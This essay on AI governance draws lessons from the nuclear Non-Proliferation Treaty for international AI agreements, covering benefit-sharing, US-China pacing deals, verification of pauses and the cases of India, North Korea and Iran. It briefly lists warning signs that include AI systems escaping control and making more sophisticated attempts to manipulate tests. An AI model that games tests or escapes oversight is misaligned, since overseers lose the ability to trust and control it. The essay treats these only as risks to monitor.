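*Access through an interface*, with the weights staying on the developer's machines, takes the least effort for the receiver but is not always the cheapest option. At early 2025 prices, a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly income per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling fast, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection.

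*Weights* let a country adapt a model to local languages or needs, but the sponsor cannot take them back. *Applications* are narrower products, such as a system for diagnosing disease or advising farmers. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with applications and basic digital infrastructure, because they do a lot of good at little risk.

*Income* could come from taxes on AI companies, shares in them, or a promise like the Windfall Clause, under which a company would give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Money is the most useful benefit to a government whose main problem is not a lack of AI. It is also the easiest to promise and then not pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

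Dennis and colleagues discuss these advantages and risks without scoring them, so the ratings below are rough.

| Benefit | Value to the receiver | Ease of withdrawal | Contribution to dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, given power and engineers | Low at first, but old chips lose value | High in large numbers |
| Hosted computing | High for local developers | High | Moderate, since the provider can monitor use |
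| Access through an interface | High for users with internet, low for developers | High | Low to moderate, depending on the provider's safeguards |
| Weights | High, given chips to run them | None, though the sponsor can withhold the next version | High for a powerful model, since users can remove safeguards |
| Applications | Moderate | High if hosted, otherwise low | Low for most |
| Income | High | High for future payments | Indirect, since money can buy chips |

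These three properties matter together. Suppose a benefit is worth *b* to a member, and that the sponsor can take back a fraction *r* of it if the member leaves. Suppose also that it adds *e* to the value of building the forbidden capability. The benefit then adds *b* to the value of staying in the agreement and (1 − *r*)*b* + *e* to the value of leaving. It strengthens the member's restraint only if

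*rb* > *e*

With invented numbers, access to a model through an interface might have *b* = 3, *r* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5, which gives a net incentive to stay of 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2. The model's weights might be worth more, say *b* = 4, but with *r* = 0.1 and *e* = 1.5 the result is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, a net incentive to leave. A benefit that a country keeps after leaving gives it no reason to stay. Such a benefit can still persuade a government to sign, and a sponsor that releases improved weights every year can withhold the next release.

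This is close to what the nuclear record suggests. Taiwan's need for fuel every year restrained it, whereas a reprocessing plant would have kept working even if the United States objected. By the same reasoning, an AI sponsor should prefer supplying services over equipment, and equipment over model weights.

A benefit that is easy to withdraw makes its receivers dependent on the sponsor, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the sponsor could later threaten to cut off access to extract concessions on something else. If a government sees a 20 per cent chance each year of losing access, it will put the chance of keeping the service for five years at only 0.8⁵, or about a third. It will then value the offer less, or spend money on alternatives. There is therefore a trade-off between *r* and *b*. A sponsor could reduce the problem by letting a joint body decide when to suspend a member, or by setting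 aside computing power that it cannot refuse to provide for unrelated reasons, as the IAEA does with uranium in Kazakhstan.

### When the benefit is also the danger

A nuclear supplier can sell reactor fuel while withholding weapons-grade material, but AI has no separate weapons-grade form. If AI's civil and military value come from the same general capability, increasing the benefit also makes the forbidden use more tempting, so *e* rises with *b* in the condition above.

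Sharing technology could also intensify competition between rivals. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which sharing narrows the gap between the leader and a lagging state. The lagging state may then join a race it would otherwise have considered unwinnable.

The objection holds for models but is weaker for services. A benefit favours restraint when *rb* exceeds *e*, and both can grow as models improve. If *e* is always a third of *b*, for example, the sponsor must be able to take back more than a third of the benefit, however capable the model becomes. Access through an interface can meet this condition more easily than access to weights, because the user gets the model's answers but not the model itself. The developer can refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts. A government planning an attack would also hesitate to describe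 it to a model on a foreign company's servers.

That hesitation limits civil use, because the same government may not want to send medical records or tax data abroad. It would prefer to run the model on its own machines, the arrangement sponsors have most reason to refuse. Hosting the model in the receiving country under joint control would be a compromise, but the host government could seize the machines.

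A second reply draws on Miller's explanation of nuclear restraint. As a country depends more on AI in its hospitals, schools and factories, it has more to lose if access is cut off, and the users and companies that rely on the service lobby to keep the agreement. Japan's nuclear industry did this after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because it might disrupt their plans for spent fuel.

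Countries that are cut off from a foreign AI model will keep some of the capability they gained from it. Engineers who have spent years building on the model will know a good deal about building their own, and they may have saved its answers to train another. Civil nuclear programmes also left countries with lasting expertise. By one count that Miller cites, 21 countries have built fuel-cycle facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. These countries are *latent* nuclear powers, able to build a bomb faster than others. An AI bargain would probably produce latent AI powers too, and they could move faster than latent nuclear powers, because a skilled team that obtains enough chips does not first have to build an enrichment plant.

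### When the benefit is already free

A sponsor can bargain only with benefits that people cannot get elsewhere. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from those that somebody deliberately shares. The more benefits spread through markets, the fewer a sponsor has left to offer. Dennis and colleagues list this as the first challenge to benefit-sharing. They noted in January 2025 that most of the world could already download models close to the best available. The leading open-weight models are still only months behind the best.

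An offer is worth only what it adds to the best alternative. If a country values a year's access to the sponsor's model at 10 and a free model at 8, the sponsor's offer adds 2. The country would not accept intrusive inspection for that gain unless it included something the country badly needed, such as defences against the newest cyberattacks.

Free models, however, make chips and hosted computing more valuable, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on. Dennis and colleagues note more generally that each AI resource is worth more to a country that has the others. The Indian government has made open models a core part of its plans for homegrown AI applications, but it still has to find the computing power. Open weights therefore shift the sponsors' bargaining power from models to computing, and barely change the bargaining value of money and infrastructure.

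A second reply is that free models exist because companies choose to release them. Dennis and colleagues think the supply may depend on the market staying competitive, which it might not as training costs rise. Governments might also agree to stop companies from releasing models above some level of danger. Models already in circulation would remain but fall further behind each year, so access to newer ones would regain some of its value.

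Such an agreement would need China, since Chinese companies release the best open models. Nuclear exporters had the same difficulty getting every important seller to accept the same rules. By Miller's account, American companies had won only four of the export orders among some sixty reactors then under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. The United States could no longer achieve much by withholding only its own reactors. But the five main countries that supplied reactors all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a buyer could not escape safeguards by changing supplier. AI has no equivalent group that includes both the United States and China.

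Sponsors could try to solve the problem by creating the scarcity themselves, but this would be worse. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly preserves its own lead. Receiving countries would be right to see this as the return of something they had lost. The suppliers' restrictions on enrichment met the same complaint, even though few members had any economic reason to want that technology, whereas almost all of them want AI.

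## What the leading powers give up

The non-nuclear states asked for more than technology. In Article VI, the armed states also promised to negotiate about their own weapons, and keeping that promise would mean giving up far more than reactors or crop-breeding projects. Russia and the United States have since cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths from the Cold War peak, yet many other members believe the armed states have broken their word. Understanding why those members believe this despite the cuts is necessary for any effort to get the leading AI countries to hold back.

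### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In an advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, agreed unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The judges split on the question the General Assembly had asked them, whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful.

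The opinion is not binding, and the General Assembly had not asked about Article VI. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs in the 1940s and 1950s, later sought a binding ruling by suing the nuclear powers. In 2016 the Court's president cast the deciding vote to dismiss the case against Britain, on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the suit began. No international court has decided whether a nuclear-armed state has broken Article VI.

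At the 2000 Review Conference the armed states accepted a more specific list of commitments, known as the thirteen steps. They gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to bring the test ban into force, negotiate an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, preserve the treaty limiting missile defences, make reductions irreversible and report regularly on their progress. The United States left the missile defence treaty two years later. According to Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the test ban still cannot enter into force without ratification by nine states, including the United States, Russia and China. Talks on fissile material have been stalled for decades. The moratorium on testing has done better, as none of the five has announced a nuclear test since 1996. Washington accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which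 China denies.

In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official who helped draft the rules for NPT reviews, calls the 2000 undertaking a legal commitment. But a review conference cannot amend the treaty, and the armed states treat its final documents as political promises. By 2005 the United States was unwilling to reaffirm the thirteen steps.

The armed states also argue that disarmament depends on security. The treaty's preamble partly supports this view, because it treats easing tension between states as a way to facilitate disarmament. At the 2026 Review Conference, China blamed the lack of progress on a worse security landscape and "a certain nuclear superpower" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I*, 2026). Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, blamed China's build-up and Russia's suspension of New START (*Statement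 by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Yeaw also said that Article VI binds all five armed states and that the United States had proposed arms control talks among them.

China's delegate answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. Russia had proposed observing the New START limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. Each government could therefore point to a negotiation that it favoured and another government was refusing, which makes a duty to negotiate in good faith very hard to enforce.

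The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states that includes Brazil, Egypt and Ireland, replied that disarmament "should not be conditioned by a security context". Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, add that the armed states create much of the security environment to which they want to link their duty to disarm. They are right, and this is the main weakness of the conditional reading. If the armed states can decide whether the conditions for disarmament have been met, the non-nuclear states have no date on which they can complain that disarmament is overdue.

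### Fewer warheads and no limits

By 1985 the two superpowers had roughly 63,600 nuclear weapons, according to the introduction to *Experts Assess NPT Review Conference* (Meyer, Jáquez and colleagues, 2026). Rauf puts the present American and Russian total at roughly 10,000, which is about 84 per cent lower and makes up about 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons. Yeaw told the conference that the United States had eliminated thousands of weapons since the 1990s and presented this as evidence that it takes Article VI seriously.

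Most of these cuts followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The non-nuclear members took no part in those talks and could not stop either side from ending the agreements. The last agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving both arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers (Arms Control Today, *Nuclear Disarmament Requires Action Not Just Words*, 2026). The combined limit of 3,100 warheads was less than a third of the number the two countries own, but the treaty also provided for inspections and data exchanges until Russia suspended its participation.

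All five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, and some are expanding them. China has added roughly 100 warheads a year since 2023, according to Sethi and Samudra. Another decade at that rate would add 1,000, about a fifth of the average of the US and Russian stockpiles. China is therefore far from matching either country's total, but its growth gives both a reason to refuse limits that exclude it.

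By 2017 many non-nuclear states had stopped waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. That year 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same rules to every member. The treaty entered into force in 2021 and now has 99 parties, more than half as many as the NPT, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. France, its most aggressive critic, says it undermines deterrence and endangers European security.

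The ban requires little new from most of its members, since they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and it places no obligation on countries that stay out. Its supporters hope to change opinion instead. In IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026), Susi Snyder of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that "increasing the stigmatisation" of the weapons could help change the armed states' positions. So far this has not removed any warheads, and such norms may take generations to matter, if they ever do.

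### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from about 130 of the NPT's 191 parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of a final document early to leave more time for bargaining. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the first draft was 13 pages long and the last was eight.

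Most of the important cuts concerned disarmament. The table compares earlier wording with the final draft.

| Subject | Earlier language | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between armed states | Negotiations on disarmament, pursued urgently | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate" arms control discussions later |
| Promises made in 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| Catastrophic humanitarian harm | Caused by "any use" of nuclear weapons | Caused by "nuclear war" |
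| The treaty's permanent extension | Does not mean permanent possession of the weapons | Removed |
| No first use, a successor to New START, a halt to making fissile material for weapons | Included | Removed |
| Binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states | Their "right" | Their "interest" |
| National reports by the armed states | Required by a conference decision | Voluntary |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |

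Flatoff and Kimball describe the five armed states, which agreed on little else, as working together to "methodically eliminate" anything that would have committed them to specific action. Russia wanted "ultimate and complete elimination" of the arsenals in place of "total elimination". American and Polish delegates disputed the phrase about "any use", arguing that one detonation might not have catastrophic consequences or that repeating the phrase would weaken deterrence. The armed states were cooperating to avoid restraints on themselves, unlike the superpowers of the 1960s, which had colluded to restrain other countries.

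The item on human control was the conference's only attempt to limit AI. Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland, South Korea and others wanted the nuclear-armed states to keep people in charge of nuclear command systems. The reference disappeared from the text after Russia called it unnecessary. The request was modest, since it would not have required any state to give up warheads.

The other members did win one argument, over the test ban. The United States tried to remove support for it, but most states refused, and the final draft still called on the nuclear-armed states to ratify the ban. Rauf complains that a phrase recognising a norm against testing was deleted. Both accounts can be right, because a text can urge ratification without recognising an existing norm.

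The American and UN officials also disagreed about the treaty's purpose. Yeaw had opened by listing all three pillars, and said on 1 May that the disarmament article was "not an aspiration". But according to Rauf, the American delegation said in its closing statement that this was the non-proliferation treaty, "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the closing session, does not include that remark, but it quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, calling non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin". She said the armed states were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises regardless.

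### The sentence on Iran

The conference failed to agree mainly because of a dispute over Iran, not disarmament. Paragraph 15 of the last draft stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Viet called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse and never put the draft to the conference, so no state formally blocked it. The United States then proposed separately adopting the paragraphs on improving reviews. Russia, China and Iran opposed this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

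This was the third review conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia did so over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. All three failed over a regional conflict rather than over Article VI.

Chatham House thinks that another issue, such as North Korea or Ukraine, might have caused a breakdown in 2026 if Iran had not. Many delegations also criticised the draft in their closing remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). But the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final text, and the New Agenda Coalition said that many non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility". The older grievance over disarmament explains why the document was so thin. Even so,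 the non-nuclear states would probably have accepted the little it gave them on disarmament if the sentence on Iran had not prevented agreement.

A failed conference is also a poor measure of the treaty's health. Gustavo Zlauvinen, who presided over the 2022 conference, points out in the collection by Meyer and colleagues that only four of the eleven conferences have adopted a final document by consensus. One was in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their peak. Washington and Moscow wanted that conference to succeed, which evidently mattered more to the outcome than the number of warheads.

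The armed states have suffered little measurable harm from breaking their disarmament promise. María Antonieta Jáquez, a Mexican disarmament official writing in a personal capacity, expects the non-nuclear states to keep complying with the treaty. In her view, the treaty's reviews exist partly because most of its specific duties fall on those states and the five armed states can veto any Security Council action against themselves. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador, suspects that many members feel "buyers' remorse" about making the treaty permanent in 1995, because they gave up their leverage. If Knopf is right about the indirect effects of disarmament, the damage will be weaker support for new inspection rules and sanctions rather than a rush of countries building bombs.

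### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

The leading country has offered to give up its advantage before. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have surrendered its monopoly to an international authority. According to Hatz's summary, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) regards the years after the war as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, helped by the shock of the bomb and a sense of crisis. The plan failed, and the paper attributes its loss of support to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

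The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. Under the American plan, the authority would take control of mines and plants in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then set up a control system. Either order would leave one side exposed if the arrangement collapsed halfway. The Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb under the American plan, and the Americans would have to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building under Gromyko's.

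Pausing AI development makes this problem easier in one way. A government can stop a training run in a day and restart it just as quickly, so it loses much less by pausing first than by dismantling bombs first. But its rival also gains less from a pause that is so easy to reverse. The leader that pauses keeps its chips, its researchers and the weights of its best model, and could resume development while still ahead.

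Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw a harsher conclusion from the plan's failure, arguing that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Because they trace the NPT to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, they think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would be and what they would gain by holding back together.

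The timing fits, since by 1968 each superpower could destroy the other. But mutual vulnerability did not make them disarm, and they kept adding warheads for years after signing the NPT. Vulnerability explains Articles I to III much better than Article VI. If the same pattern holds for AI, the United States and China could agree fairly soon to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else, but would take much longer to accept limits on themselves.

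*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which the leading country does accept a limit. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build something far more capable, and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to develop AI slowly and lets China verify that it does. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. This reverses the NPT's arrangement, because the country that is ahead accepts the inspectors. The scenario also suggests that it might take a threat of war to win such a concession.

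### Staying behind and catching up

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development could take at least two forms, and people who argue over a "slowdown" often have different ones in mind. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries freeze their work where it is, China stays six months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree on a ceiling at the level of the best American system, China can keep working until it reaches that ceiling, and the American lead disappears.

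*How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, and then give up throttling in exchange for a pacing agreement that binds both countries. Arms control offers a precedent. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. It deployed them when talks stalled, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap the whole class. But the threat to hold China back loses value as Chinese companies learn to do without foreign technology.

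Chinese commentators already suspect the motives behind a freeze on AI development. Experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to press on shared the aim of containing China. According to a July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). NIPP expects that American companies would largely obey the rules because courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

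The two suspicions are compatible because they concern different deals. China fears a freeze, which would favour the leader, while the United States fears a ceiling, which would favour the follower. NIPP's worry about cheating applies to both deals and is a good reason to insist on inspection, but it does not show that inspection must fail. New START set the same limit on deployed warheads for the United States and Russia, and China seems unlikely to accept a ceiling on AI that is less equal, so the main thing the United States would give up is its lead.

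Neither President Trump nor President Xi has shown much interest in such a bargain. In mid-September 2026, shortly before they were due to meet, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The Cold War precedent may even make Beijing less willing to agree. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls that when he told a Chinese counterpart how long the superpowers took to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

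### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development each would slow or pause when the signs appear. They would not negotiate about speed. Wagman led the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, and thinks a pact can work between governments that don't trust each other. Washington and Beijing will not soon agree about censorship or military uses of AI, but neither gains if its own systems escape control or help someone make a biological weapon.

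Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in chip use. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Detection only has to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

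This promise is better designed than Article VI. The nuclear-armed states can always say that security conditions are not yet right for disarmament, whereas both sides could check a list of warning signs against evidence. It also requires nothing of either government today. But the leading country will usually trigger the signs first. If it stops alone, its rival catches up, so the leader has a reason to dispute every sign. If a sign in one country requires both to stop, the follower has to stop because of something its rival did. The two governments would have to settle this before the first warning sign appears.

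*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that verified pauses like the one in Plan A become harder to police while both sides are complying. Both countries keep getting more computing power, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In one of the paper's examples, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 once it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

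A simple calculation gives the same ratio. Suppose inspectors have a constant chance of finding a secret project, at a rate of *λ* per month. The chance that they find it within *T* months is

1 − *e*^(−*λT*)

If the detection rate, *λ*, is 0.2 per month, a figure chosen only for illustration, inspectors have a 91 per cent chance of finding a project that takes 12 months but only a 59 per cent chance of finding one that takes 4.4 months. To bring the chance of finding the shorter project up to 91 per cent, *λ* would have to rise by a factor of 12 / 4.4, or 2.7. The leading countries would therefore have to keep admitting more inspectors or stop adding chips as well. Forgoing more chips would be a real sacrifice, since they also want them for hospitals, offices and armies.

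Companies have money at stake too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. A company that pauses alone cannot slow its competitors, so it may fall behind without making the world any safer.

### Measuring the limit

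The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both urged the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI down, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. To limit capability itself, governments or companies would first need a way to measure it.

One possible yardstick is *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage of *N* tokens and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

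perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives them a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that no company's model could go below. An agreement could state this floor as a single number, which would not go out of date as a limit on training compute does. A model with a perplexity of 5 counts the same whether it took 10²⁶ operations to train or a hundredth of that.

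But predicting text well is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay at the agreed floor and keep building more powerful systems.

A serious weakness of limiting perplexity is that it could push AI development into areas the limit does not measure, making that development harder to follow. The 1972 arms control agreement limited the number of missile launchers, and both superpowers responded by putting more warheads on each missile. They still found the agreement worth having, and later agreements counted warheads. An AI agreement could similarly start with a limit on perplexity and add tests of what models can do, though AI companies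 can change their methods much faster than missile builders could.

### Limits between leaders and promises to the rest

All of these plans are closer to arms control than to the NPT. Under New START, each side limited its weapons because the other did, and neither needed anything else in return. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, says a deal to pace AI would likewise require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. The NPT is a bargain between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that agree to go without them. The countries that go without have to get something in return, and part of that was supposed to be restraint by the countries that have the weapons.

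Other countries would gain from an American and Chinese limit on advanced AI, as they gained when the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals. Their risk of catastrophe would fall without them giving anything up. But they would have no say in the terms. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, they would have no seat on the governing council unless it expanded.

A bargain is also needed if the leading powers have a higher ceiling than everyone else. Under a single ceiling, countries that are behind may rise to it, and they have the same legal position as the leaders and give up only what the leaders give up. Unequal ceilings would again create two classes of states, and the lower class would ask what the upper class owes it and by when. Article VI shows how little a promise without a date is worth to states in the lower class. Those states could do little by themselves, because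 a ban signed only by countries without frontier AI would not bind the leading developers, just as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does not bind the nuclear powers.

The other countries might instead ask to link their promises to the leaders', so that their own limits lapse if the leaders' limits do. The NPT has no such link. Its non-nuclear members are bound permanently, while New START, the last limit on the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. A link would give the leaders a strong reason to keep their agreement going, but it would also make everyone's restraint depend on the relationship between two rivals. If the NPT had contained such a clause, New START's expiry would have released more than 180 countries from their promise not to build the bomb.

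## Outsiders, cheating and withdrawal

The NPT sets no penalty for breaking it and cannot make a state join. Other governments decide how to treat states that stay out, cheat or leave, and they have done so very differently. India stayed out, built nuclear weapons and got civil nuclear trade anyway. North Korea joined, cheated and left. Iran is still a member, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. An AI agreement would have to deal with states like these, possibly with much less time to react.

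### India's exemption

India could have joined the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which after its 1974 test would have meant giving up its weapons programme and opening every nuclear plant to inspectors. It refused, and lost most of the nuclear trade that Article IV promises to members. Its own mines produced too little uranium to replace imports, and by the mid-2000s its power reactors were running well below capacity. After India tested more bombs in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years.

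In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade. India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors (some still under construction) under permanent safeguards. Six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them. India promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its 1992 rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tougher terms until the last days. India did not have to join the treaty, reduce its arsenal or stop making bomb material.

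Critics were right that foreign fuel for the civil reactors would free Indian uranium for weapons, but the embargo had not prevented an Indian arsenal, and the exemption put eight more reactors under inspection. The damage to the treaty's fairness is harder to excuse. Countries such as Brazil had renounced the bomb and accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and India now got the same trade while keeping its weapons and opening only part of its nuclear program to inspection.

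Few countries could get the terms India got, because Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China and as a customer. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. China built more reactors in Pakistan anyway, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. An AI agreement that withholds chips from outsiders would come under the same pressure to make an exception once a large outsider became valuable as a market or an ally.

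### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The treaty allows eighteen months for this. Inspectors soon found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, and the Security Council called on it to comply. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended its notice. The board later suspended all technical aid except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency in June 1994, although the IAEA considered the safeguards agreement still binding.

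The United States then offered North Korea a new bargain, the Agreed Framework of 1994. As NTI summarises it, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors and its reprocessing plant, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, it would get energy, economic and diplomatic benefits, including two light-water reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. Most poor countries that had kept their promises never received anything comparable. But the deal stopped the known plutonium production for eight years, and the likely alternative in 1994 was war.

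North Korea said the deal gave it a "unique status" under the treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, called this "legally untenable" in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. In the announcement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, it called the IAEA "a servant and a spokesman for the US".

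According to the Acronym Institute, ElBaradei pointed out that Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea answered that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. A briefing by the International Peace Institute (2010) listed North Korea's status and the adequacy of the withdrawal rules among the problems facing that year's review conference.

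North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Repeated Security Council sanctions have made the country poorer but have not stopped the programme. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, put the arsenal at about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier (Metro Seoul, 2026). South Korea's defence minister estimated 80 to 120 in August, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026).

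North Korea's withdrawal exposed a serious gap in Article X. A member can learn to make bomb material under the treaty's protection and then leave legally, without having to return what it acquired as a member. No other country has done this yet. North Korea had advantages that most states lack, including China's reluctance to let it collapse and artillery within range of Seoul. Its isolation also makes it an unattractive example.

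### Iran under attack

Iran joined the treaty at the start and has received some of its benefits, including a power station at Bushehr. It also secretly built an enrichment plant, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes what followed. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

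On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined the twelve-day war. Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started.

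The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores the material.

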